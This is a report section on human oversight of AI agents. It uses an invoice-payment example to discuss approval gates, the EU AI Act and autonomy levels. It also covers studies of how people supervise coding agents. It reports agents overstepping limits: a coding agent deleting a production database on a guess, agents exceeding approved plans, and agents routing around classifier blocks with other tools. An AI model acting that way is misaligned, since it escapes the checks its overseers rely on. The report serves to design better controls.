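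Rejecting an action doesn't always stop it. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared what happened after approval and rejection in 59 public n8n workflows. In four of them, the action went ahead after the rejection. Three of these sent a customer a reply, queued a video for production or published a social media post without checking the reviewer's answer. The fourth followed its rejection path but recorded the item as approved. The researchers chose workflows with approval steps that were easy to interpret, so the share may differ elsewhere. All four workflows contain a human gate, so a survey that only looks for gates, as Tang and colleagues' did, would not detect the fault.

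### Separation of duties and two-person approval

Separation of duties means that no single person can carry out every step of a sensitive process. The computer scientist David Clark and the accountant David Wilson illustrated it in 1987 with a purchase, in which different people authorise the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and authorise the payment. Someone who controlled all four steps could order from a fictitious company and pay it for nothing, but if the steps are divided among four people, the fraud requires a conspiracy.

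Two-person approval requires two people to approve the same action. Banks use it for large transfers, and software teams use it for code changes, which a second programmer has to approve before release. It keeps a careless or dishonest person, or an intruder with a stolen password, from completing the action alone.

Two-person approval cannot replace separation of duties. Suppose a purchasing manager invents a supplier and forges the delivery note. Two clerks who compare the documents will find them in order, but a warehouse employee who records deliveries independently will have no record of the goods. Neither safeguard works if everyone involved is part of the fraud.

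An agent can undo the separation between proposing and approving payments without anyone noticing. If it runs under a clerk's login, it can do both, and both steps will be logged under the clerk's name. The agent therefore needs its own account with no approval rights. Dividing the work between two agents helps little if the same forged email can mislead both. The company should also separate approving payments from changing the rules, because an employee who can do both could raise the 50,000-euro cap and then approve almost any payment.

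### When a second approval adds little

In August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon but sent them nearly $900 million. Judge Jesse Furman described the bank's three-person check in his 2021 ruling. A contractor entered the payment, a colleague checked it and a Citibank manager approved it. Staff had to set three fields in the software to keep the loan principal inside the bank, but all three people believed that one was enough. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and Citibank won its claim to that money only on appeal in 2022.

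The value of a second approval depends on how many of the first reviewer's misses it catches. Suppose the first reviewer stops 60% of wrong payments and the second stops a share *q* of the rest. Together they stop a share 0.6 + 0.4*q* of wrong payments. If the expected loss per payment is 20 euros without review, it is 8 euros after the first review. The second review then averts 8*q* euros per payment and costs 3 euros.

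| Second clerk | *q* | Stopped by both together | Loss averted by the second review, in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the documents independently | 60% | 84% | 4.80 |
| Mostly trusts the first clerk | 10% | 64% | 0.80 |

The second review saves more than it costs only if *q* is above 37.5%. It can do harm if the first clerk checks less carefully because someone else will look at the payment. If the first clerk's detection rate fell to 40% and the second caught 10% of the wrong payments the first missed, the two together would stop 46% of wrong payments, fewer than one careful clerk would stop alone.

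Two approvals make more sense for the 100 riskiest invoices, which contain four of the five wrong payments. The expected loss there is still 64 euros per invoice after the first review, so a second review covers its cost if it catches about 5% of what the first missed. The company could also make the reviews more independent by hiding the first clerk's decision from the second, or by having one clerk phone the supplier about the account while the other asks the warehouse about the goods.

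### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI intended for certain uses in eight areas, among them employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

Adding an approval step does not take a system out of the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base classification on a system's purpose and count human involvement only as evidence that its task is narrow or preparatory. Companies cannot avoid the rules by splitting a task among several agents, because the guidelines treat linked actions that serve a high-risk purpose as one system. Some listed uses, such as credit scoring, cover only natural persons, so a tool that assesses only companies falls outside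 those uses.

The invoice pipeline is probably not high-risk, since paying suppliers is not a listed use. But if the company used a model to evaluate its clerks by how many planted invoices they caught, that model would probably fall under the employment heading. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that a company creating an agent for a purpose such as performance management can take on the duties of a provider, the organisation that develops a system. These duties are much heavier than those of a deployer, the organisation that uses it.

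The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the law's text as amended in July 2026. Providers have to design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
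- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

This list covers both the ability to judge and the power to stop. It is weakest on automation bias, because people who know about a risk can still miss errors. Most of the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study did so despite a warning. Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no detection rate to test it against.

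For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, Article 14 also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The law's recitals, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justify this rule by the serious consequences of a wrong match. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, according to the extract in Statewatch's *Annex I*.

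The word "separately" guards against a second approver who relies on the first, though the article does not specify whether the second person may see the first person's answer. The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. In those fields, a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

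### What deployers have to do, and from when

A company that buys an agent from someone else still has its own duties. Commission guidelines on transparency, quoted in Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), describe the deployer as whoever takes responsibility for deciding to use a system and for how it is used. Taking that responsibility does not necessarily require technical control of the system.

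The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties for high-risk systems. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell workers before using it at their workplace. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when they follow its instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

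Under these rules, a company could not give the job to a clerk who lacks authority to refuse a payment. The duty to provide "support" could reasonably include access to the contract, but Article 26 doesn't define the term.

The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. For the listed uses, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and national enforcement arrangements, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The law also softened a duty that applies to all AI systems, so companies must now take measures to support their staff's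 learning about AI rather than ensure that staff know enough about it.

### Meaningful involvement and automatic limits

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under guidelines that EU data-protection authorities revised in 2018, a company cannot avoid this restriction just by having an employee sign every decision. The employee's involvement has to be meaningful, which means they need the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

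A clerk who cannot open the contract would fail that test. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, clerks who reject whatever the ranking software flags may be leaving the decision to the software. The regulation protects people, so this could matter to a self-employed supplier who is refused payment, but not to a supplier that is a limited company.

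The US market-access rule for brokers, which Knight Capital violated, relies on automatic limits instead of a person's judgement. A broker's systems must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or that appear erroneous because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these safeguards, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule. This makes the chief executive, who can fund better safeguards, responsible along with the trader who places the orders.

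A preset limit works when harm is fast and measurable, such as too many orders in a minute, but someone has to look at the case to decide whether a particular supplier deserves an exception. The invoice company needs both a cap that no clerk can lift and an employee who can investigate a refused payment and release it if it is correct.

### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

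Her 2019 paper examines Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at altitude. Two chosen cases cannot show how often this happens, but they illustrate what the invoice company should avoid. A clerk whose name is on the cleaning firm's payment is easy to blame for an order that someone else mistyped.

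In a 2022 paper, Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies legitimise faulty systems, because an agency can point to the overseer when someone questions the algorithm. Green would require agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

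The low detection rate among Anthropic's testers supports Green's concern, but the much higher rate in Yan's experiment suggests that the outcome depends on how the company designs the review. Green's remedy also suits a private company. The invoice company could refuse to rely on its gate until a month-long test with planted invoices shows that the clerks catch enough of them.

Besides detecting errors, an approver can hear appeals. A supplier whose payment the company has refused needs someone who can listen to the complaint, look at the case again and change the result. Where data-protection law permits a fully automated decision, it usually gives people a similar right to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Reviewers may also judge appeals better than initial approvals, because the person complaining points out the suspected error and brings new evidence. However, an appeal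 helps only when someone has a reason to complain, and a fraudster who received a payment does not.

This reply is convincing only if the approver has real authority. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly reports that oversight depends on the person's AI literacy, training and authority. A clerk who has a reject button but cannot see the contract offers the supplier little and bears most of the risk Elish describes. The company can reduce that risk by dividing responsibility according to control. The clerk answers for making the checks the screen allowed, and the finance manager answers for the workload, the spending limits and the documents clerks can open.

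### What an approval record must contain

Dividing responsibility in this way requires a record that shows what the clerk could have known. For each decision, the invoice company should store five things:

| Item | What to store | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | The exact amount, account and invoice number | Whether the bank received the payment that the clerk approved |
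| Evidence shown | Copies of the documents as they appeared on the screen | Whether the clerk could have noticed the error |
| Approver | The person's own login, role and spending limit on that day | Whether they had permission |
| Time | When the clerk opened the request and when they answered | Whether they had time to check |
| Outcome | The decision, the reason and what the bank then did | Whether the decision took effect |

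A link to the supplier's file is not enough, because the file may change before anyone investigates. In the cleaning firm's case, the stored evidence would contain a matching invoice and order but no contract, which would clear the clerk and point to the purchasing department. The times are weaker evidence. A four-second decision suggests that the clerk didn't check, but they could also take three minutes without checking.

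Evidence of an action's outcome has to come from the system where the action took effect. Deng and colleagues recorded four events for each approval: the person's decision, the tool call the agent produced, the moment the software sent it, and the resulting change in the business records. The earliest point where these disagree is the place to look for the fault. In their tests of CrewAI, a framework for building agents, 336 of 672 approved actions never ran after a pause, although the software had saved the approvals.

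In another test, a reviewer approved a bank transfer on the condition that a reserve remained in the account. A different payment then used up part of the reserve, and the software made the transfer anyway in all four trials. The tests concentrated on situations where failures seemed likely, so they don't show how common such faults are. The invoice company should store any condition attached to an approval. Just before paying, the payment program should check that the condition still holds and that the action is identical to the approved one.

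Neither the agent nor the approver should be able to edit the record. The company also needs to record rejections and unanswered requests, since nobody can find a wrongly rejected invoice, or a rejection that had no effect, from a log of approvals alone. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping the logs of high-risk systems may be too short for payments, because an overcharge like the cleaning firm's can go unnoticed until the contract comes up for renewal. The simplest rule is to keep each approval as long as its invoice.

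## How agent autonomy changes the checkpoints

The more an agent does between two human decisions, the more the result depends on choices that nobody approved. An approval record covers one action, such as a payment of 4,000 euros to a particular account. If the agent spent an hour before the payment deciding which emails to read, whom to contact and which records to correct, the approval record shows little of that work.

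### Autonomy, capability and permission

An agent's autonomy is separate from its capability (how well it performs a task) and its permissions (what its tools and credentials allow it to do). In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They regard it as a deliberate choice, not an automatic result of a better model. For example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has fewer permissions and more autonomy than an agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback.

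The invoice company can change the agent's capability, permissions and autonomy separately. A better model makes the agent more capable, and a login for the supplier records adds a permission. Letting the agent finish a morning's batch before anyone reviews the work increases its autonomy, even if the model and the login stay the same.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang distinguish five levels of autonomy by the role that remains for the user. Each suits a different checkpoint, shown here with invented invoice examples:

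| Level and role | Who does what | Suitable checkpoint | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | The user starts or accepts each action | A clerk asks the agent to find an old order |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over the agent's part | Review of the shared plan and of each handover | The agent drafts a correction while the clerk phones the warehouse |
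| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks the user for knowledge and preferences | Plan approval, then questions at agreed points | The agent asks whether the company accepts part deliveries |
| 4. Approver | The agent asks only when it gets stuck or is about to do something consequential | An approval gate on listed actions | A clerk approves each payment above a set amount |
| 5. Observer | The agent decides everything, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off | Monitoring and an emergency stop, inside a tight isolation boundary | The agent sorts incoming emails overnight |

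The levels describe a whole agent, but a company usually needs a different human role for each kind of action. The same invoice agent could look up orders with the clerk as observer and send payments with the clerk as approver, while only an employee changes bank details. The roles can also be hard to tell apart. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports that participants in a survey pilot found them difficult and slow to interpret as answer options. The final survey used a simple five-point scale instead.

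The "user" in this framework can be another AI agent. An agent at level four may therefore get all its approvals from a second agent, with no person involved. A company that adopts the levels should record whether each approver is human.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang also propose a way to measure an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and counts as level five if its success rate reaches a threshold *T*. If it falls short, a user joins in, at first only to approve or reject actions and then more actively each round, until the agent reaches *T*.

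This test measures how much help an agent needs, not how much supervision its mistakes justify. The invoice pipeline pays 99.5% of invoices correctly without review, so with *T* at 99% it would count as level five even though it loses 20,000 euros a day.

The proposal for certificates is easier to apply. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy an agent may have, and the developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or surroundings changed. The invoice company can apply the same rule internally by reconsidering the agent's autonomy whenever it gives the agent a new tool.

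### Plans and changes of scope

A gate attached to an action, such as sending a payment, works no matter which steps the agent takes to reach that action, but only for actions that the designer can list. It does not catch harm that comes from a combination of actions that each look harmless.

Suppose the company guards against fraud by writing to the contact address on file before it changes a supplier's bank details. A fraudster posing as the supplier first asks the agent to update the contact address, which looks routine. A week later, the fraudster asks it to change the bank details, and the company's warning letter goes to the fraudster. A reviewer who saw either request alone would have little reason to refuse it, so the software should show all recent changes to a supplier's record alongside each new request.

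Plan approval lets a person see the whole task before it begins. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions, but an agent can depart from a plan after approval. The approval limits the agent only if software can compare the agent's actions with the plan. A useful plan therefore lists the systems the agent will use, the records it will change, the people it will contact and the most it may spend. Software cannot check actions against a sentence as vague as "resolve the mismatch with the supplier".

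The agent should check with a person again when the task grows beyond the plan. For example, a clerk may approve a correction to one supplier's order numbers, and the agent then finds the same error in the records of 40 other suppliers. It could fix them all in a minute and may well be right, but the clerk approved only one correction, and a mistake would now affect 41 suppliers. Developers in the survey reported intervening in coding work for similar reasons, including when an agent misunderstood the task or changed more than they had requested.

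### Budgets for authority, money and time

A budget limits how much an agent can do before a person looks again, whichever steps the agent chooses. It can cover money, working time, tool calls, or authority, such as how many records the agent may change or how many people it may contact. When any part of the budget runs out, the software pauses the case and sends it to a person.

The right size depends on how quickly a mistake grows. Let *c* be the cost of one check, *p* the probability that any given action starts the agent on a wrong course, and *h* the cost of undoing each action from then until the next check. If a person looks after every *n* actions, about *np* errors begin in each interval and each affects about *n*/2 actions. The average cost per action is then

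*c*/*n* + *phn*/2,

which is lowest when *n* = √(2*c*/(*ph*)). With a check that costs 3 euros, an error in one action out of 100 and 5 euros to undo each affected action, the best interval is about 11 actions. Checking every action would cost about 3 euros per action, compared with 55 cents at the best interval.

The company should check in proportion to the square root of the error rate, which limits how much autonomy a better model justifies. If the error rate falls to a quarter of its current level, the company should check half as often. The error rate would have to fall to a sixteenth to justify checking a quarter as often.

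The formula assumes that every check finds the error and that someone can undo the damage. Any single action that can cause a large, irreversible loss, such as a payment to a fraudster, needs its own gate, however small the budget.

### Speed and interruption

An agent that makes one tool call every five seconds makes 720 an hour. A person who needs 30 seconds to understand each call can follow only 120 of them, or one in six, while doing nothing else. Someone watching the agent can therefore check only a sample of its work, even if every call appears on the screen.

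Monitoring software can check all 720 calls and alert a person to unusual ones, but the alert only helps if the person responds in time. In ten minutes, the agent makes another 120 calls. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. For anything close to a commit point, the monitor should therefore pause the agent until a person lets it continue.

A pause can be partial. The software can hold outgoing messages and payments while the agent keeps reading, or let the agent finish its current case but not start new ones. People will use the stop button more readily if a false alarm wastes a few minutes instead of a morning's work. Ending the agent's process is the last resort. All these controls belong in the program that carries out the tool calls, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may also misunderstand an instruction to stop.

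### Handovers and refusals

A task can lose part of its meaning when one agent passes it to another. Suppose a clerk asks an agent to find out why a cleaning firm's invoice doesn't match its order, without promising the firm any money. The agent tells a second agent, which writes the company's emails, to settle the invoice with the supplier. The second agent, which never received the clerk's condition, writes that payment will follow on Friday.

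The software can reduce this risk by attaching the clerk's original words to every delegated task. The receiving agent should also have no more permissions than the agent that delegated the task. Claude Code's classifier checks a task before it is handed over, and a company can add its own check at that point. All the agents on a case need to share one budget. Otherwise, an agent with a limit of 20 tool calls could start five others with 20 calls each, giving the case 120 in total.

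An agent that is refused an action may try another route, and often this is intended. Cursor, whose coding tool PocketOS was using, also has a mode in which a classifier reviews some of the agent's actions. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and sends the agent an explanation. The agent can then often narrow the action, pick a different tool or avoid the risky step. Only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at all. These are Cursor's own figures, and they measure convenience, not how many of the alternative routes were safe.

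If the payment program refuses a payment to a supplier, the software should also hold any other payment to that supplier, any credit note and any change to the supplier's record until a clerk has looked at the case. The agent can then keep investigating, but it cannot get the same result through a different tool call.

### A safe place to stop

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause damage. Suppose the agent is replacing an order line for ten chairs with two lines of five, because the supplier delivers in two instalments. Someone stops it after it has deleted the old line and added the first new one. The order now shows only five chairs, so the next invoice, for the remaining five, will fail to match the order even though the invoice is correct.

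A database can prevent this if the agent makes the three changes as one transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none does. Payments and emails leave the database, so they need a written trail instead. Before each such action, the software records what it is about to do, and afterwards it records the result. A stop could then work as follows:

1. The software refuses all new tool calls.
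2. It completes or reverses any database transaction in progress.
3. It holds messages and payments that have not yet left the company.
4. If it has recorded the start of an outside action but no result, it asks the bank or the mail system what happened before anyone tries again.
5. It cancels the agent's credentials and gives a named clerk a list of what the agent has finished and what remains.

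The last step matters because outsiders may be waiting. If the agent has told a supplier to expect an answer by Friday, the supplier will still expect one after the company switches the agent off.

### How people supervise coding agents

In Anthropic's February 2026 study, experienced Claude Code users automatically approved all of the agent's actions more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more often. The median turn, or stretch of independent work, lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

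Anthropic could see only individual tool calls from agents that customers built themselves. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler.

Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls. In manual checks, its "no human involvement" labels were nearly always correct, but it sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. The 87% and 67% figures for human involvement are therefore upper limits, and at least a third of the calls on complex tasks involved no human.

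Only 0.8% of the calls in the study's sample appeared to be irreversible actions, but that is still about 8,000 of 998,481 calls, and the share of tasks that include one could be much higher. If every task took 125 calls and ended with one irreversible action, 0.8% of calls would be irreversible, but every task would include an irreversible action. Anthropic could not connect the calls into sessions, so it could not determine whether the irreversible actions were spread across all tasks or concentrated in a few.

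### Better-targeted supervision, or less of it

Anthropic interprets experienced users' habits as a shift from approval to monitoring. It argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its testers had to answer every prompt and still had a low detection rate, which supports that argument.

The interruption rate is weaker evidence that people are watching closely. Users who approve each action can reject a bad one at the prompt, but with automatic approval they can only interrupt, so interruptions would rise even if people corrected the agent no more often. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users gave missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% users had enough help or wanted to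 take the next step themselves.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* further supports the view that supervision is eroding. Among surveyed developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Those who gave their agents more autonomy did this more often. So did those who knew of security or privacy incidents or other worrying practices, perhaps because heavy users hear of more incidents and face more approval prompts. The 203 developers described their own habits, and the researchers did not aim for a representative sample.

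A developer may review an agent's finished code carefully but approve the commands that produced it with little scrutiny, assuming the code review will catch any problem. That assumption fails when a command deletes data or exposes a password, because neither leaves a trace in the code.

The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* supervised agents by setting limits beforehand, planning with them, watching them work and reviewing the results. The study describes their aim as efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which is risky because the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues missed many silent defects.

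None of these studies measured how many harmful actions people catch when they monitor an agent instead of approving its actions. The evidence therefore shows that supervision changes as people gain experience, but not that it improves. A test could plant harmful actions in both kinds of session and compare the detection rates.

The erosion view is more worrying for payments than for code. Developers can run a program to see whether it works, and Anthropic notes that the shift may be slower or look different where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. An invoice clerk who lets the agent work alone may not learn for weeks that a payment was wrong. Until then, the clerk may grow to trust the agent only because nobody has complained.

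### Questions that the agent asks

An agent can also limit its own autonomy by stopping to ask. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster than people's interruptions. Anthropic's model also sorted the reasons for these stops. The most common were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
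| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

Such questions are useful because the agent has information about the task that outside rules don't take into account. If an invoice could belong to either of two orders, the agent can ask the clerk which one was meant, and a quick answer may prevent a wrong payment. Anthropic trains its models to ask in such cases, but cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as its planning mode may cause some of the stops.

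An agent's questions depend on the same judgement that they would have to correct, so they are not an independent safeguard. An agent that believes a forged email sees no reason to ask about it. PocketOS's agent guessed that its deletion would affect only the test environment, and an agent does not ask about a guess it considers safe to act on. The agent also chooses how to word the question. If it asks whether to pay an invoice today or on Friday, the clerk may not consider whether the company should pay it at all.

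The company should therefore never treat the agent's frequent questions as a reason to remove a gate. The agent's requests for credentials should go to whoever manages the company's logins, because granting one widens the isolation boundary. A clerk who wants to get a case moving should not make that decision.

### What companies run in production

Companies that run agents for real users mostly let them take only a few steps before a user has to give input, according to Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Agents in Production*. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described a system in production or in a pilot. Of the 60 who answered the question about autonomy, 68% said their agent runs at most ten steps before it needs input from a user (95% confidence interval about 56% to 79%), and 47% said at most four. Agents ran for longer in the wider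 sample that included prototypes and research systems.

The interviews suggest that the limits are deliberate. Sixteen of the 20 teams defined the sequence of tasks in advance. One system that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up coverage, reviews medical need and identifies risks in that order, and the agent has freedom only within each task. Only one team let its agent explore without such a structure, and it used a sandbox with automatic checks on the result. Other teams gave their agents read-only access or the same permissions as the employee using them. Some had a model score each answer, sent the doubtful ones to experts and also sampled the confident ones.

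These results seem to conflict with those of Tang and colleagues, who found a human gate in only 2.78% of public n8n workflows. Part of the difference comes from the data sources. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through professional networks and events for agent developers, and kept only systems that had reached users. The n8n files are published designs, not records of systems in use.

The larger difference is what each study counted. Tang and colleagues looked for an explicit approval step between a model and an outside action. Pan and colleagues asked how many steps an agent can take before a user has to provide input, which need not be an approval. An assistant that searches three documents, answers an employee and waits for the next question belongs to the group with at most four steps, even though it has no approval step. The "user" in the production survey could be another program,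 but 92.5% of the deployed agents mainly serve people, who will usually read the output. An n8n workflow, by contrast, can start when an email arrives, with nobody present.

A short run can still be unsafe. The seven-step invoice pipeline could go from an incoming email to a completed payment and still count among the agents that run at most ten steps. Neither study measured what share of consequential actions a person approves before they take effect. Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025 and warn against treating the percentages as fixed, so agents in production may well run longer now.

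### An invoice agent that can contact suppliers

Suppose 60 of the 1,000 daily invoices fail to match an order, and clerks spend 15 minutes on each. At one euro a minute, this costs 900 euros a day. The company wants the agent to resolve these cases by writing to suppliers and correcting records. Both powers are new, so the company has to decide again what the agent may do alone:

| Action | What the agent may do alone | What goes to a person |
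|---|---|---|
| Read records | Orders, deliveries and the file of the supplier in question | Access to another supplier's file |
| Write to the supplier | Two messages per case, chosen from a set of standard questions, to the address on file | Any other wording, a third message or an attachment |
| Correct a record | The order number and delivery number attached to the invoice | Prices, quantities and contact details |
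| Change bank details | Nothing | Every change |
| Propose a payment | Up to the amount of the order | Every payment that depends on a correction |

The standard questions keep the agent from promising money or revealing another customer's prices, and ordinary code can enforce them. Contact details are off limits because the warning letter about new bank details depends on them. The reader, the model without tools, processes supplier replies and returns only an order number and a delivery number. A fraudster who has broken into a supplier's mailbox can therefore pass along a false order number but not a new bank account.

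The agent may use up to 20 tool calls and 15 minutes of working time on each case. It refers the case to a clerk if the supplier has not answered after five working days, or if it discovers a problem that affects more than one invoice. For example, if a supplier has changed its numbering system and 30 invoices fail as a result, the clerk makes one decision about all of them instead of letting the agent correct them one at a time.

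A clerk can pause the agent at any time. The software then holds unsent messages, finishes or reverses the correction in progress, and keeps the related payment on hold. The supplier's next reply goes to the clerk.

If the agent settles 45 of the 60 cases and passes the other 15 to a clerk, who spends ten minutes on each, those 15 cost 150 euros. Reviewing the 45 payments that depend on the agent's corrections costs another 135. The company saves 615 euros a day, before the cost of running the model. But one wrong payment costs 4,000 euros, so a few bad corrections would use up the saving. If reviewers catch 60% of the resulting wrong payments, the company breaks even when 0.85% of the corrections are bad. If they catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, it breaks even at 0.40%. Both figures assume that clerks working by hand would have made no such mistakes, an assumption that favors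 the clerks.

The company can begin with a clerk approving every message and every correction, then relax this requirement for one kind of action at a time. A short trial is not enough, because the company needs about 750 corrections in a row without a bad one to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.40% are bad. At 45 corrections a day, that takes 17 working days. The company then has to wait several more weeks for complaints from suppliers, since the clerks will have missed some errors. It has to restart the count whenever it introduces a new model or tool.
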